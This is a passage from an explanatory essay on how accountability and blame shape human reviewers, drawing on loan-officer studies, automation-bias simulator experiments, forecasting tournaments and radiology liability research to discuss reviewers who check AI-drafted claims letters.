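Her report is evidence that she lends badly but is good at noticing trouble. If s is larger than d, the bad lending counts for more and her reputation suffers.

Suppose s is 0.80 and d is 0.75. If the officer reports the problem, the bank's confidence in her falls from 50% to 43%. If every officer keeps quiet and nobody checks, the bank learns nothing from her silence and its confidence stays at 50%, so she doesn't report it.

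Now suppose a successor will take over the loan. The successor isn't to blame for the problem, so she has no reason to hide it, and she has an even chance of spotting it. If she reports it, the bank's confidence in the first officer falls to 20%. If she finds nothing, it rises to 60%. If the first officer stays silent, the bank's confidence in her now averages 40%, below the 43% she gets by reporting the problem herself.

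This doesn't always work. If d were 0.60, reporting the problem would leave her at 27%, and she would still do better to keep quiet.

The model also fits two differences between officers. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled, did not change their ratings as a handover approached. Ratings were also more optimistic for firms whose borrowing from the bank had grown most under the officer. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the bank did not assign firms to officers at random.

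The timing suggests that self-interest mattered more than sincere attachment. An officer who sincerely overrated her borrowers, as makers overrated their origami, would have no obvious reason to change her mind when a handover was due. The coming handover might have prompted her to look again, but that alone would not explain why bad news harmed the careers only of officers who had been in charge for some time.

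### New executives and old loans

In *Escalation at the Credit Window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) studied the same problem among bank executives, following 132 California banks over nine years. Executive turnover predicted both how much banks set aside for expected loan losses and how much they wrote off in bad loans, as one would expect if executives are slow to give up on loans made under their own leadership, as in Staw's investment experiment.

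But no rule set when these executives left, and a bank with many bad loans may replace its executives because of them. New executives can also be biased in the opposite direction from their predecessors. They have a selfish reason to write off a lot at once, since people will blame their predecessors for the losses and later results will look better by comparison.

In Argentina, this doesn't seem to have been a serious problem. New officers rarely downgraded the firms they inherited, probably because their predecessors had already reported most of the bad news. Around a scheduled handover, the outgoing and incoming officers' ratings also predicted default about equally well. The researchers believe the bank expected evidence for a downgrade, which would have made it harder for new officers to invent bad news.

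### Officers who answer for the accuracy of a rating

Having a lot at stake in their ratings made the Argentine officers less honest, but at other banks, higher stakes made reviewers better at the job.

Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, studied a large state-owned bank in China. Before 2002, a group of officers rated each borrower and no individual answered for the result. After reforms in 2002 and 2003, one officer signed each rating, and the bank could hold that officer liable if an inaccurate rating led to bad loans. The bank made the change to prepare for foreign competition after China joined the World Trade Organization, not because particular officers had performed badly.

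Ratings ran from 1 to 8, with 8 the safest. The table shows the share of loans that borrowers repaid in full and on time. It leaves out the two lowest ratings, which almost no borrower received before the reform.

| Rating | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57.7% | 72.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 49.3% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| 7 | 56.1% | 95.2% |
| 8 | 61.7% | 100% |

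Before the reform, a borrower rated 6 was less likely to pay on time than one rated 3. Afterwards, repayment was better at each step up from 3. The improving economy may explain why repayment rose in every row, but not why the ratings became better at separating good borrowers from bad ones. After the reform, borrowers rated one point higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to repay in full, with other borrower characteristics held constant. Before it, there was no difference.

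Officers could have protected themselves by giving everyone lower ratings. The average rating did fall slightly, from 5.47 to 5.29, even though borrowers' finances looked healthier. But lowering every rating by the same amount would not have improved the order in which officers ranked borrowers. Interest rates also became better predictors of default, so the bank as a whole seems to have known more about its borrowers, rather than just recording what its staff already knew.

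The main weakness is that Qian and colleagues compare one bank before and after a broad reform, without comparing it to a similar bank that did not go through the reform. The reform also changed other parts of the lending process, so liability for ratings may not explain all of the improvement.

Cole, Kanz and Klapper, in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, avoided this problem by running an experiment. They recruited experienced loan officers from banks in India, who made 14,675 decisions on real applications that a lender had already processed. The officers saw only what the lender had known at the time. In each session, they judged six applications, including four for loans that had performed well, one for a loan that had gone bad, and one that the lender had rejected. The officers weren't told the mix.

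The researchers randomly assigned the officers different pay contracts. Under the basic contract, officers earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed, 10 for rejecting an application and nothing for approving a loan that defaulted. A stronger contract also penalised them for approving loans that defaulted. A third paid them for every loan they approved, whether or not it defaulted.

Compared with the basic contract, the stronger one cut approvals of bad loans by 11 percentage points but barely changed approvals overall. Profit per approved loan rose by roughly $150 to $175, or about 3% of the median loan. The officers also looked for more evidence. In sessions where they had to pay 3 rupees to open each extra section of an application, they opened about one more section under the stronger contract than under the basic one. A change in their approval threshold alone would not easily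 explain this.

Officers who earned money for every approval approved about 8 percentage points more of the loans they assessed, including more bad ones. They also gave applicants better risk ratings, although the ratings did not affect their pay and the staff running the sessions never reviewed them. Cole and colleagues could not tell whether the officers had persuaded themselves that the loans were safe, looked less carefully for problems or wanted their ratings to match their approvals.

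The stronger contract's effect also depended on prompt payment. Officers who had to wait three months for their money under the stronger contract opened no more sections than officers paid immediately under the basic contract. Outside an experiment, some delay is unavoidable because a bank has to wait to see whether a new loan defaults. The researchers could pay immediately because they already knew how every loan had turned out.

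### Answering for the rating or for the loan

All these officers faced some form of outcome accountability, but they answered for different outcomes. An Argentine officer who downgraded a firm was admitting that a loan she managed had gone bad. A Chinese officer could give an applicant a low rating without admitting any failure of her own, because the bank hadn't yet made the loan and a committee would decide whether to make it. She faced liability only if she rated a borrower too highly and it then failed to pay. The officers in the Indian experiment had no prior dealings with the applicants.

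An officer who is liable for the accuracy of a loan's rating has a reason to find and report trouble, but being responsible for the loan itself can give her a reason to hide what she finds. In the claims manager's terms, both raise the blame for a missed fault, but responsibility for the loan also makes reporting a fault more embarrassing.

However, the studies also differ in timing. The Chinese and Indian officers judged applications before anyone in their position had committed to a loan, whereas the Argentine officers reported on loans they already managed. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger found a similar difference between people who thought before taking a position and those who thought afterwards. None of the bank studies separates the two explanations. A bank could do so by paying officers for accurate ratings of loans they had already made and comparing those ratings with ones from officers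 who had not made the loans.

The Argentine rule comes closest to such a test. Under it, officers stayed in charge of their loans but faced a penalty if a successor exposed an inaccurate rating. Their ratings became much more accurate, but only when the handover was near.

Under the Chinese reform, too, no single officer controlled the whole decision, because the committee that approved loans included at least one person who had taken no part in the earlier steps. The study is therefore evidence for personal liability combined with an outside check. It doesn't show that officers would rate borrowers just as well if they also approved the loans.

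### What rotation can cost

Rotating loan officers works by letting a successor show what her predecessor missed or hid. If the successor can't prove it, a planned departure may let the predecessor escape blame.

In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) found this problem at a public-sector bank in India that moved its loan officers about every three years. They studied more than 43,000 crop loans that 44 officers made to farmers. The farmers kept no accounts and filed no tax returns, so the officers relied mostly on personal knowledge, such as whether a borrower was honest or had relatives who could help in a bad year. Farmers repaid each loan in a single payment after twelve months, so a loan that an officer made in her last year would usually come due under her successor.

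Loans that officers made in the last six months of their expected tenure were 10% more likely to default than earlier loans. Those from the last three months were 18% more likely to default, and those from the last month 22% more likely. Default was common, at 63% of loans, partly because the bank had little power to enforce repayment.

Bhowal and colleagues argue that outgoing officers took less care in choosing borrowers. If a loan later failed, the bank couldn't tell whether the outgoing officer had chosen the borrower badly or the successor had neglected the loan, so each could do less work and blame the other.

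Loans that officers would normally have handed over performed worse even when the officer stayed longer than expected and handled them to the end. This suggests that the trouble began when the officer made the loan, though new officers might also have needed time to get to know the farmers. Weaker evidence suggests that incoming officers also neglected the loans they inherited. Among loans that changed hands, those that spent longer with the second officer defaulted more often.

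At the same bank, rotation also worked as intended where there was something to check. As their departure approached, officers seem to have become more careful about what others could verify, though less careful about everything else. They became less likely to lend to borrowers whose bank records showed an earlier default, which a successor could easily point out.

Rotation also breaks up useful working relationships. Qian and colleagues found that ratings predicted repayment better when the officer and the branch head had worked together longer. They attribute this to easier communication, though the bank had not paired people at random. The Argentine bank kept officers in place for three years, even though their ratings were unreliable between rotations. Hertzberg and colleagues suspect it did so because more frequent moves would have lost what the officers knew about their borrowers.

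### What this means for reviewing AI

Our claims manager is in much the same position as a second-year loan officer. Her firm could hand the review to someone else on a date she knows in advance, let the successor recheck a sample of the drafts she approved, and tell her that an error she reports herself will count less against her than one the successor finds.

The bank evidence suggests that she would report more faults as the date approached, but that a single distant date would have little effect while it was still far off. Hertzberg and colleagues recommend random rotation, so that any officer might be moved but not all are. Rechecking randomly chosen drafts might have a similar effect with less effort, although the researchers tested neither method.

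Rotation works only if the successor has evidence. AI systems are often easier to check than farmers, because a firm can save each input, each draft and each decision the reviewer made. Those records can show a successor that the manager approved a letter that misquoted the policy. If the firm doesn't keep them, or if quality is a matter of taste, the manager's position is more like that of the officer with crop loans, and she may make the checkable parts look good and neglect the rest. If the vendor updates the model in the same week as the handover, the firm may not be able to tell whether the manager missed a fault or the update introduced it, unless it can still run the old version.

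Paying reviewers for accuracy also requires the firm to find out which decisions were wrong. In the Argentine sample, about 13% of firms defaulted within a year, so the bank soon learned which ratings had been wrong. But a claimant who is wrongly denied may never appeal, and dangerous failures of an AI system may be too rare to distinguish a careful reviewer from a lucky one. A firm could avoid some of these problems as Cole and colleagues did, by giving reviewers old cases with known outcomes and paying them immediately for correct decisions. However, that would reward reviewers only for finding the kinds of fault the firm already knows about.

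One alternative is to separate the jobs, so that the manager runs the tool and an independent reviewer assesses it. Hertzberg and colleagues object that a borrower may not cooperate with an officer whose only job is to find bad news. The people who build or run an AI system might be equally guarded with an independent reviewer, who would be more willing to report faults but might therefore know less about where to look for them.

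The career mechanism applies to human reviewers. An AI model that checks another model's work has no portfolio of firms to lose, and there is no reason to assume that replacing it every few months would make it more honest. A second model could still find errors that the first missed, but the benefit would come from the extra check rather than from the threat of exposure making the first model more honest.

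## Operators and forecasters told they will answer for their performance

Loan officers in India judged applications more carefully when a bad approval cost them money, and reforms at a Chinese bank suggest the same effect. Those officers were assessing borrowers, but since the 1990s psychologists have run similar tests on people who check machines, mostly students or pilots with an automated aid in a simulated cockpit. These experiments resemble AI review more than the bank studies do, because participants had to decide whether to believe a machine that was usually right. However, none of the participants had made or chosen the aid, so catching its mistakes did not embarrass them. The experiments therefore show how accountability affects a reviewer who has no stake in the tool.

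### Relying on an aid known to be imperfect

Automation bias means following an automated aid, or assuming nothing is wrong because it gives no alert, without checking other available evidence. An operator makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it. She makes a commission error when she follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it. The claims manager would make an omission error if she overlooked a missing document because the tool didn't flag it. She would make a commission error if she followed the tool and signed a refusal that the policy on her desk didn't support.

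In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies, Skitka first measured how much of the problem comes from having an aid at all. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their aircraft, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

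On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

They did this even though they thought the aid missed some events. On average they guessed that it announced about 81% of them, when it announced 94%. A student who never looked at a gauge and did whatever the aid said would have got 88 of the 100 events right. Students with the aid averaged 88.7, and students without it averaged 83.7. If all that matters is the total score, and there is a joystick to manage as well, constant checking may not seem worth the effort. But an organisation employs a reviewer to get the other 12 events right.

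Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They answered that question after the flights, so some may have agreed to explain their own inattention. The finding is still a reason to ask what happens when people are told they are responsible.

### Answering for accuracy or for something else

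In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick again gave students a simulated flight task and an imperfect aid. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who did not have to justify anything. Having to justify response speed or target tracking did not bring the same benefit. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, adds that accountability improved performance on the task as a whole.

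Both kinds of error fell, so accountability seems to have improved detection and not just moved the threshold for acting. If students had only become quicker to press buttons, they would have missed fewer unannounced events but obeyed more wrong instructions. If they had only become warier of the aid, they would have obeyed fewer wrong instructions but noticed no more of the events it missed. The simplest way to reduce both errors was to look at the instruments more often.

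In this task, however, the gauges were always right, so people had to do little more than look at them to catch an error. A claims manager can read a letter three times and still miss the error in it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accountability makes people check, but weaker evidence that checking would help her.

The groups that didn't improve are just as relevant to her, because her bosses judge her partly by how fast claims move, which is much like holding a student to account for response speed. They shouldn't expect judging her on speed to make her read the drafts more closely.

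*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017) reports a later experiment, in which 52 students did a combat task where mistakes could mean firing on their own side. They worked with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable. This fits the flight results, since a less reliable aid gives a careful operator more mistakes to catch.

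These findings rest on few studies. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published experiments on accountability in people working with automation, although that count leaves out some work on pilots. Wilkins then had 40 people play a simulation with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed on three of eleven measures (how many resources they shared, the player's score and the partner's score), and Wilkins calls the results inconclusive.

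### Pilots who felt accountable

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) got a less encouraging result with professional pilots. They put pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have electronic displays and flight computers, through simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. When the researchers reanalyzed the data, however, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation against other evidence more often. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier paper by the same group, also reported less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

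The researchers did not assign pilots to feel more or less accountable, so their findings do not establish that organisations should try to make reviewers feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, or pilots who had just checked carefully may have felt readier to answer for what they did. In either case, training that made pilots feel more accountable might not change how much they check.

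The pilots may have responded less than the students because they already answered to their airline, regulator and passengers every working day, while the students were fulfilling a course requirement. If so, extra accountability should most help reviewers who currently have none, such as contractors who approve AI outputs anonymously, and do little for a doctor who already fears a lawsuit. However, the pilot study may also have found no significant change because it was too small to detect a modest one.

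Accountability can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Do the Right Thing* found that accountable participants in a managerial prediction task were more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were good. An organisation that asks an accountable reviewer how sure she is about a draft should allow for this.

### A second crew member

Many organisations respond to a missed error by adding another reviewer. In another of the NASA-funded studies, Skitka tested whether this helps by comparing 48 students who flew alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot did all the tracking and button-pressing, while the co-pilot watched the same screen and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

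Having a second person made no detectable difference. On average across the study, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. In the published version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that teams and people working alone were equally likely to make either kind of error.

Missing 1.85 events out of six is a miss rate of 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so a pair would miss about 0.6 events out of six. The study had 48 crews of each size, enough to detect a drop that large. So either the two students tended to miss the same events, or the co-pilots put less effort into watching, or they noticed events and didn't speak up.

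Skitka's report cites earlier research on "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort in a group. In one experiment, by Harkins and Szymanski (1989), people spotting brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Based on this research, Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision. That goes further than the crew study supports, since the pairs did no worse than the individuals. The co-pilots also had arithmetic to do. A second reviewer who had no other task, and who recorded her verdict before hearing the first reviewer's, might well have caught more.

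The same study compared three ways of briefing the crews:

| What crews learned in training | Wrong instructions obeyed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid against the instruments | 3.31 |
| People tend to over-rely on such aids, in these two ways, and must check | 2.59 |

Only the last briefing produced a clear improvement. Ordering people to check did not reliably help, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen. None of the briefings reduced omission errors. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives the operator an occasion to remember her training. When the aid gives no instruction, nothing prompts her, so she has to keep watching. The claims manager has the same difficulty with anything the tool leaves out of a letter.

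### Reminders and warnings about AI advice

More than twenty years later, an experiment on hiring found a similar pattern. In *Check the box!* (2023), participants selected job applicants with the help of recommendations from an AI system. Those who learned the system could make errors checked more thoroughly and had a higher opinion of their own decisions. Those who learned they were responsible for the decision did not, which the researchers had not expected.

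This is consistent with the flight experiments on accountability. *Check the box!* distinguishes responsibility, a duty to do a task, from accountability, an obligation to explain and justify a decision. The students in the flight simulator had to justify what they did, whereas the participants in the hiring study only read that the decision was theirs. Many companies put a similar statement above the approve button. The hiring study suggests that the statement has little effect, and that the space would be better used to list the errors the system tends to make.

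Even a reviewer who expects to be questioned can check only what the system lets her check. Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, argue that a useful human check needs a system whose output people can verify, a reviewer able and willing to verify it, and working conditions that leave time to do so. They think that strength in one condition cannot make up for weakness in another, so the weakest sets the limit. On this view, accountability affects the reviewer's willingness, and a firm that gives her 400 letters a day and no access to the claimants' files will gain little from it. The paper argues from existing research and did not directly test whether the weakest condition sets the limit.

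The largest recent experiment on AI advice did not test accountability. Goulas and colleagues (2026) showed about 1,300 teachers in Greece a grade that was too harsh. The gap that remained between the teacher's mark and the fair one was 22% larger when the grade carried an AI label. In a hypothetical case, if teachers marked a student five points too low without the label, they would mark the student 6.1 points too low with it.

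In the study, teachers corrected a bad grade less fully when they thought it came from AI. That matters for any school that relies on teachers to catch an AI grader's mistakes. But all the teachers worked under the same accountability conditions, so the result doesn't show whether having to answer for the mark would have narrowed the gap. It also doesn't show whether the teachers failed to see how unfair the grade was or saw it and deferred anyway.

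Expecting to answer for a result could make a reviewer scrutinize the AI more or less. A teacher who expects to explain the mark to an angry parent might reread the essay. She might also stay close to the AI's grade, because "the system gave it 11 and I gave it 12" is easier to defend than a mark that rests on her judgment alone. Such blame avoidance would widen the gap.

### Results or method in a ten-month forecasting tournament

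The flight experiments don't show whether a reviewer should answer for strategies or outcomes. According to Cummings, the accountable students had to justify both, so their improvement can't be attributed to either one alone. Experiments that separate the two have produced opposite results.

In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared accountability for procedure with accountability for outcomes in experiments where people judged the attitudes of others. Accountability for outcomes only made judgments more scattered, without bringing them closer to the truth. Chang and colleagues recount that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates likened it to shouting at a baseball batter to get a hit.

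Chang and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament from August 2014 to June 2015, and the results favoured holding forecasters accountable for outcomes. They randomly assigned 1,850 people, most of them highly educated Americans, to answer for their accuracy, for their method, or for an equal mix of the two. Some worked alone and some in teams. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and revise their answers until each question closed. All received the same training in good forecasting practice.

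Forecasters who answered for their method received a monthly score out of 100. Half of the score was based on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, including how often they updated their forecasts and how many links they cited. The rest came from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning. Forecasters who answered for results received accuracy scores whenever a question closed, about three times a month.

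Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible. For a question with two possible answers, a forecaster who gives probability f to an event scores 2(1 − f)² if it happens and 2f² if it doesn't. So a forecast of 75% for something that happens scores 0.125. The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages:

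| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Results | 0.277 |
| Equal mix | 0.297 |
| Method | 0.330 |

To get a sense of the gap between results and method, suppose an event has a true probability q and a forecaster gives q plus a random error e that averages zero. Her expected score is:

2q(1 − q) + 2E(e²)

The first term is uncertainty that nobody can remove, and the second is the penalty for noise. Random errors of typically about 16 percentage points would worsen a single forecaster's score by 0.053, the same as the gap here, which is a substantial difference for a rule about how people are judged.

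Averaging the forecasts of hundreds of people cancels most of their errors if those errors are independent. So if outcome accountability had made individuals' forecasts noisier, as in the 1996 experiments, the group averages would have hidden most of the added noise. When Chang and colleagues scored people individually, the advantage of outcome accountability shrank to 0.018 and was only just statistically significant. On another measure of accuracy, it was not significant. An organisation that pools many reviewers' judgments can expect more benefit from outcome accountability than one that relies on a single claims manager.

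The tournament also had a group with no accountability, whose average forecast scored 0.411, worse than the accountable groups. Accountability may not explain the difference, because those forecasters also joined by a different route, used a separate platform and received no feedback on their forecasts. The lack of feedback alone could have made their forecasts worse.

### Why the experiments disagree

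The forecasters had ten months to improve, and much of the benefit of outcome accountability appeared late. On early questions, individuals who answered for results were about as accurate as those who answered for method. The advantage of answering for results emerged on later questions, so an hour-long experiment would have missed it.

Forecasters could see from world events which of their forecasts had been wrong. Those who answered for results also got a score each time, but those who answered for method didn't get a breakdown of their accuracy scores until the season was over. The tournament therefore compared different combinations of accountability and feedback, and some of the credit may be due to the feedback.

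The kind of task matters as well. When a good procedure is known and conditions are stable, making people answer for following it is a sensible way to get good results. Political forecasting has no such procedure. Across all three groups, people who reported using the recommended practices more often were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate. Perhaps the better forecasters had chosen to use the practices anyway, and paying others to use them did not make those people equally accurate. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) pooled the research on this question up to November 2020. Hondrich and Ruschemeier summarise the result as favouring process accountability on easier tasks and outcome accountability on harder ones.

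Outcome accountability probably helps when people know how to improve or can learn how, and otherwise mostly makes them anxious. Students in the flight simulator improved within one session when they answered for accuracy, which difficulty alone doesn't explain. They already knew how to do better, because they only had to look at the gauges. The forecasters didn't know how at first, but they had months of feedback to learn from. The people judging others' attitudes in 1996 had no obvious method and no time to find one. This explanation fits all three results, but no single experiment has tested it.

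A firm deciding what a reviewer of AI output should answer for can consider whether each task is more like reading a gauge or making a forecast. Checking whether a claims letter quotes the policy correctly is like reading a gauge, and the reviewer could reasonably answer for getting it right. Judging whether the letter is fair to an unusual claimant is more like forecasting. Answering for results could improve that judgment over time, but only if someone regularly tells the reviewer which letters were unfair.

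### What answering for method adds

Forecasters who answered for their method persuaded readers more often than those who answered for their results. The readers were other forecasters, who saw the written explanations but not who wrote them or what probability the writer had given. They changed their own forecast after 10.6% of explanations from people who answered for method, compared with 8.2% from people who answered for results. Across all groups, 85% of the changes moved the reader closer to the truth.

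If that 85% applies equally to each group, 1,000 readings of the method group's explanations would produce about 90 improved forecasts, compared with 70 for the results group. The method group's explanations were more convincing, but each change to a forecast improved the reader's accuracy by about the same amount, whichever group wrote the explanation. Chang and colleagues warn that people may think they are learning more from each other's explanations than they are.

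This could be useful in AI review. If the claims manager writes down why she rejected each draft, the next reviewer can learn what the tool gets wrong, and the vendor can try to fix it. A manager who answers only for her error rate has no reason to write this down. The forecasters who answered equally for results and method came close to the best group in both accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.297, and persuasion, with a rate of 9.9%. For a firm that wants reviewers to both catch and explain faults, the mix looks like a better starting point than results or method alone, although the researchers tested only a 50–50 split.

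### When the operator also owns the aid

The flight results do not show that more accountability would make the claims manager check more. The students answered for their own accuracy, so every error they caught in the aid's output made them look better. When the manager catches an error, she also exposes a problem with the system she bought.

In the simple model of flagging, the effect of added accountability depends on what the reviewer answers for. With blame of 10, a 0.3 chance of exposure and embarrassment of 3, she never flagged anything. If her bosses double only the blame, she flags any draft with more than a 25% chance of being faulty, which resembles what happened in the flight simulator. But if they make her answer for the tool's success, the embarrassment doubles too. The expected blame and the embarrassment are then both 6, and she still flags nothing.

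Researchers could test this with the same flight task. They would let half the participants choose between two secretly identical aids and assign one to the rest. Half of each group would have to justify their accuracy afterwards. All participants would also have to report each fault they found in the aid, because they could correct a gauge reading privately without embarrassment. If accountability increased checking in both groups but increased reporting only among people assigned an aid, the problem would be that people who chose their aid are reluctant to admit its faults.

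## Radiologists and judges who can be blamed for departing from an algorithm

Students in the flight simulator risked little by overruling the automated aid, because they could justify their decision with gauges that were always right. A radiologist who overrules an AI system has no equally reliable evidence. If the AI flags a scan, she sees nothing wrong and the patient turns out to be ill, a lawyer can tell the jury that the AI found the problem and she dismissed it. Agreeing with the AI may therefore be easier to defend even when she doubts it, and agreeing for that reason is blame avoidance.

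The radiology research deals directly with the review of AI, but most of it measures how jurors assign blame, not how radiologists work. The research on judges covers real decisions, but their algorithm was a simple points checklist. None of these radiologists or judges had built the system they used, so they had to fear blame for a bad decision rather than the embarrassment of admitting that their own tool had failed.

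### How jurors treat a radiologist who overruled an AI

In 2025 the psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* in which 1,334 American adults acted as jurors. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, about half of the participants read about a radiologist who was being sued after missing a brain bleed, and the rest read about one who had missed lung cancer. They then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

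The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case, and only the information about AI changed. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient, as reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnie in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
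| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Overruling a correct AI raised the share of people who blamed the radiologist by about 17 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 13 in the cancer case, compared with having no AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI did not clearly protect the radiologist, since the drop from 56.3% to 50% could easily be chance. So a radiologist has more reason to fear contradicting the AI than to expect protection from agreeing with it.

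Telling participants the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, especially in the brain bleed case. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic until somebody reminds them that it makes mistakes. That explanation fits the versions where the AI found the abnormality, because an AI whose alarms are wrong half the time is easy to doubt. It fits less well where the AI missed the abnormality, because a 1% error rate makes the AI seem reliable. Those participants may have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a reliable system must have been hard to see.

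The participants judged only radiologists who had missed something, not those who followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for another scan. A radiologist who fears overruling the AI will order such scans more often. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with the AI, which leads to extra tests and anxiety for patients.

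That article describes a 2026 study by the same group in *Nature Health*. The researchers gave 282 mock jurors a brain bleed case in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist had overruled it. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty. When she read it both before and after seeing the result, 53% did.

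The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so participants were holding the radiologist accountable for her method as well as the result. The 53% is close to the 56.3% who blamed a radiologist with no AI in the earlier study. This suggests that a second reading might remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, though the two figures come from different groups of people.

Bernstein acknowledges in *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), an interview with the managed-care journal AJMC, that a second reading takes time. The study also didn't test whether reading twice finds more bleeds. If a hospital adopted the practice to protect itself in court, its radiologists might hurry through one of the readings.

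### Two thresholds for one reviewer

The simple model of flagging can show how this kind of blame affects a reviewer. Suppose the claims manager's firm adds a second AI tool, a checker that reads each draft letter and reports whether it detects a fault. We start from the model's first set of figures (F = 1, q = 0.5, R = 0 and blame B = 10), under which she rejects any draft with more than a 17% chance of being faulty.

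Now suppose the blame depends on what the checker said. If she passes a faulty draft that the checker also passed, she can say that the software didn't see the fault either, and B falls to 6. If she passes one that the checker flagged, B rises to 15. She now has two thresholds:

Checker sees no fault: p > 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 6) = 25%

Checker sees a fault: p > 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 15) ≈ 12%

The probability p already includes everything she has learned, including from the checker's verdict. A good checker should change her mind about a draft, and that isn't defensive. But suppose that after weighing all the evidence, she puts the chance of a fault at 20% for each of two drafts, one that the checker flagged and one that it didn't. She will reject the first and pass the second, although she thinks they are equally likely to be faulty.

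Suppose 100 of a day's 1,000 drafts are faulty. The checker flags 80 of the faulty drafts and 90 of the sound ones. The manager's own ability to detect faults is still d′ = 1.5, and her mistakes are independent of the checker's.

| | Same blame whatever the checker said (B = 10) | Blame depends on the checker (B = 6 or 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's false alarms she overrules, of 90 | 36 | 27 |
| Faults the checker missed that she catches, of 20 | 5 | 3 |
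| All faults caught, of 100 | 82 | 81 |
| All sound drafts flagged, of 900 | 67 | 68 |

She corrects about 30 of the checker's 110 mistakes instead of about 41, but she also makes fewer mistakes of her own on drafts that the checker got right, so her overall accuracy hardly changes. A firm that tracks only her overall accuracy would not notice that she corrects fewer of the checker's mistakes, which is a serious loss if it employs her to correct them.

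These blame figures are invented, and the juror study suggests a smaller difference between them. If B moved in proportion to the verdicts in the brain bleed case, it would be about 9 when the AI had also missed the fault and 13 when the AI had found it. The thresholds would then be about 18% and 13%. Disclosing that the AI seldom misses anything would lower B from 9 to about 6 when the AI had also missed the fault, so publishing a checker's error rates could further protect a reviewer from blame for agreeing with it.

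*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyses a more general model of the same problem, in which an error leaves the decision-maker personally worse off if it went against a recommendation. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, if departing from one of the recommendations becomes worse for the decision-maker, the designer should issue that recommendation less often. For the claims firm, this would mean setting the checker to flag fewer doubtful drafts, because the manager will treat each flag too much like an order.

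### Radiologists whose disagreement stays on file

The same group had earlier tested whether radiologists actually defer to AI, which mock jurors' verdicts don't show. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the later sessions they saw results that supposedly came from AI programs, but the researchers had made them up and deliberately made 12 of the 90 wrong.

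In one session, the radiologists were told that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would be deleted. The X-rays and the AI results were the same both times. The table shows how often the radiologists made the wrong decision on the 12 X-rays that the AI got wrong.

| Session | Healthy patients sent for follow-up after a false alarm | Cancers missed after a false all-clear |
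|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |

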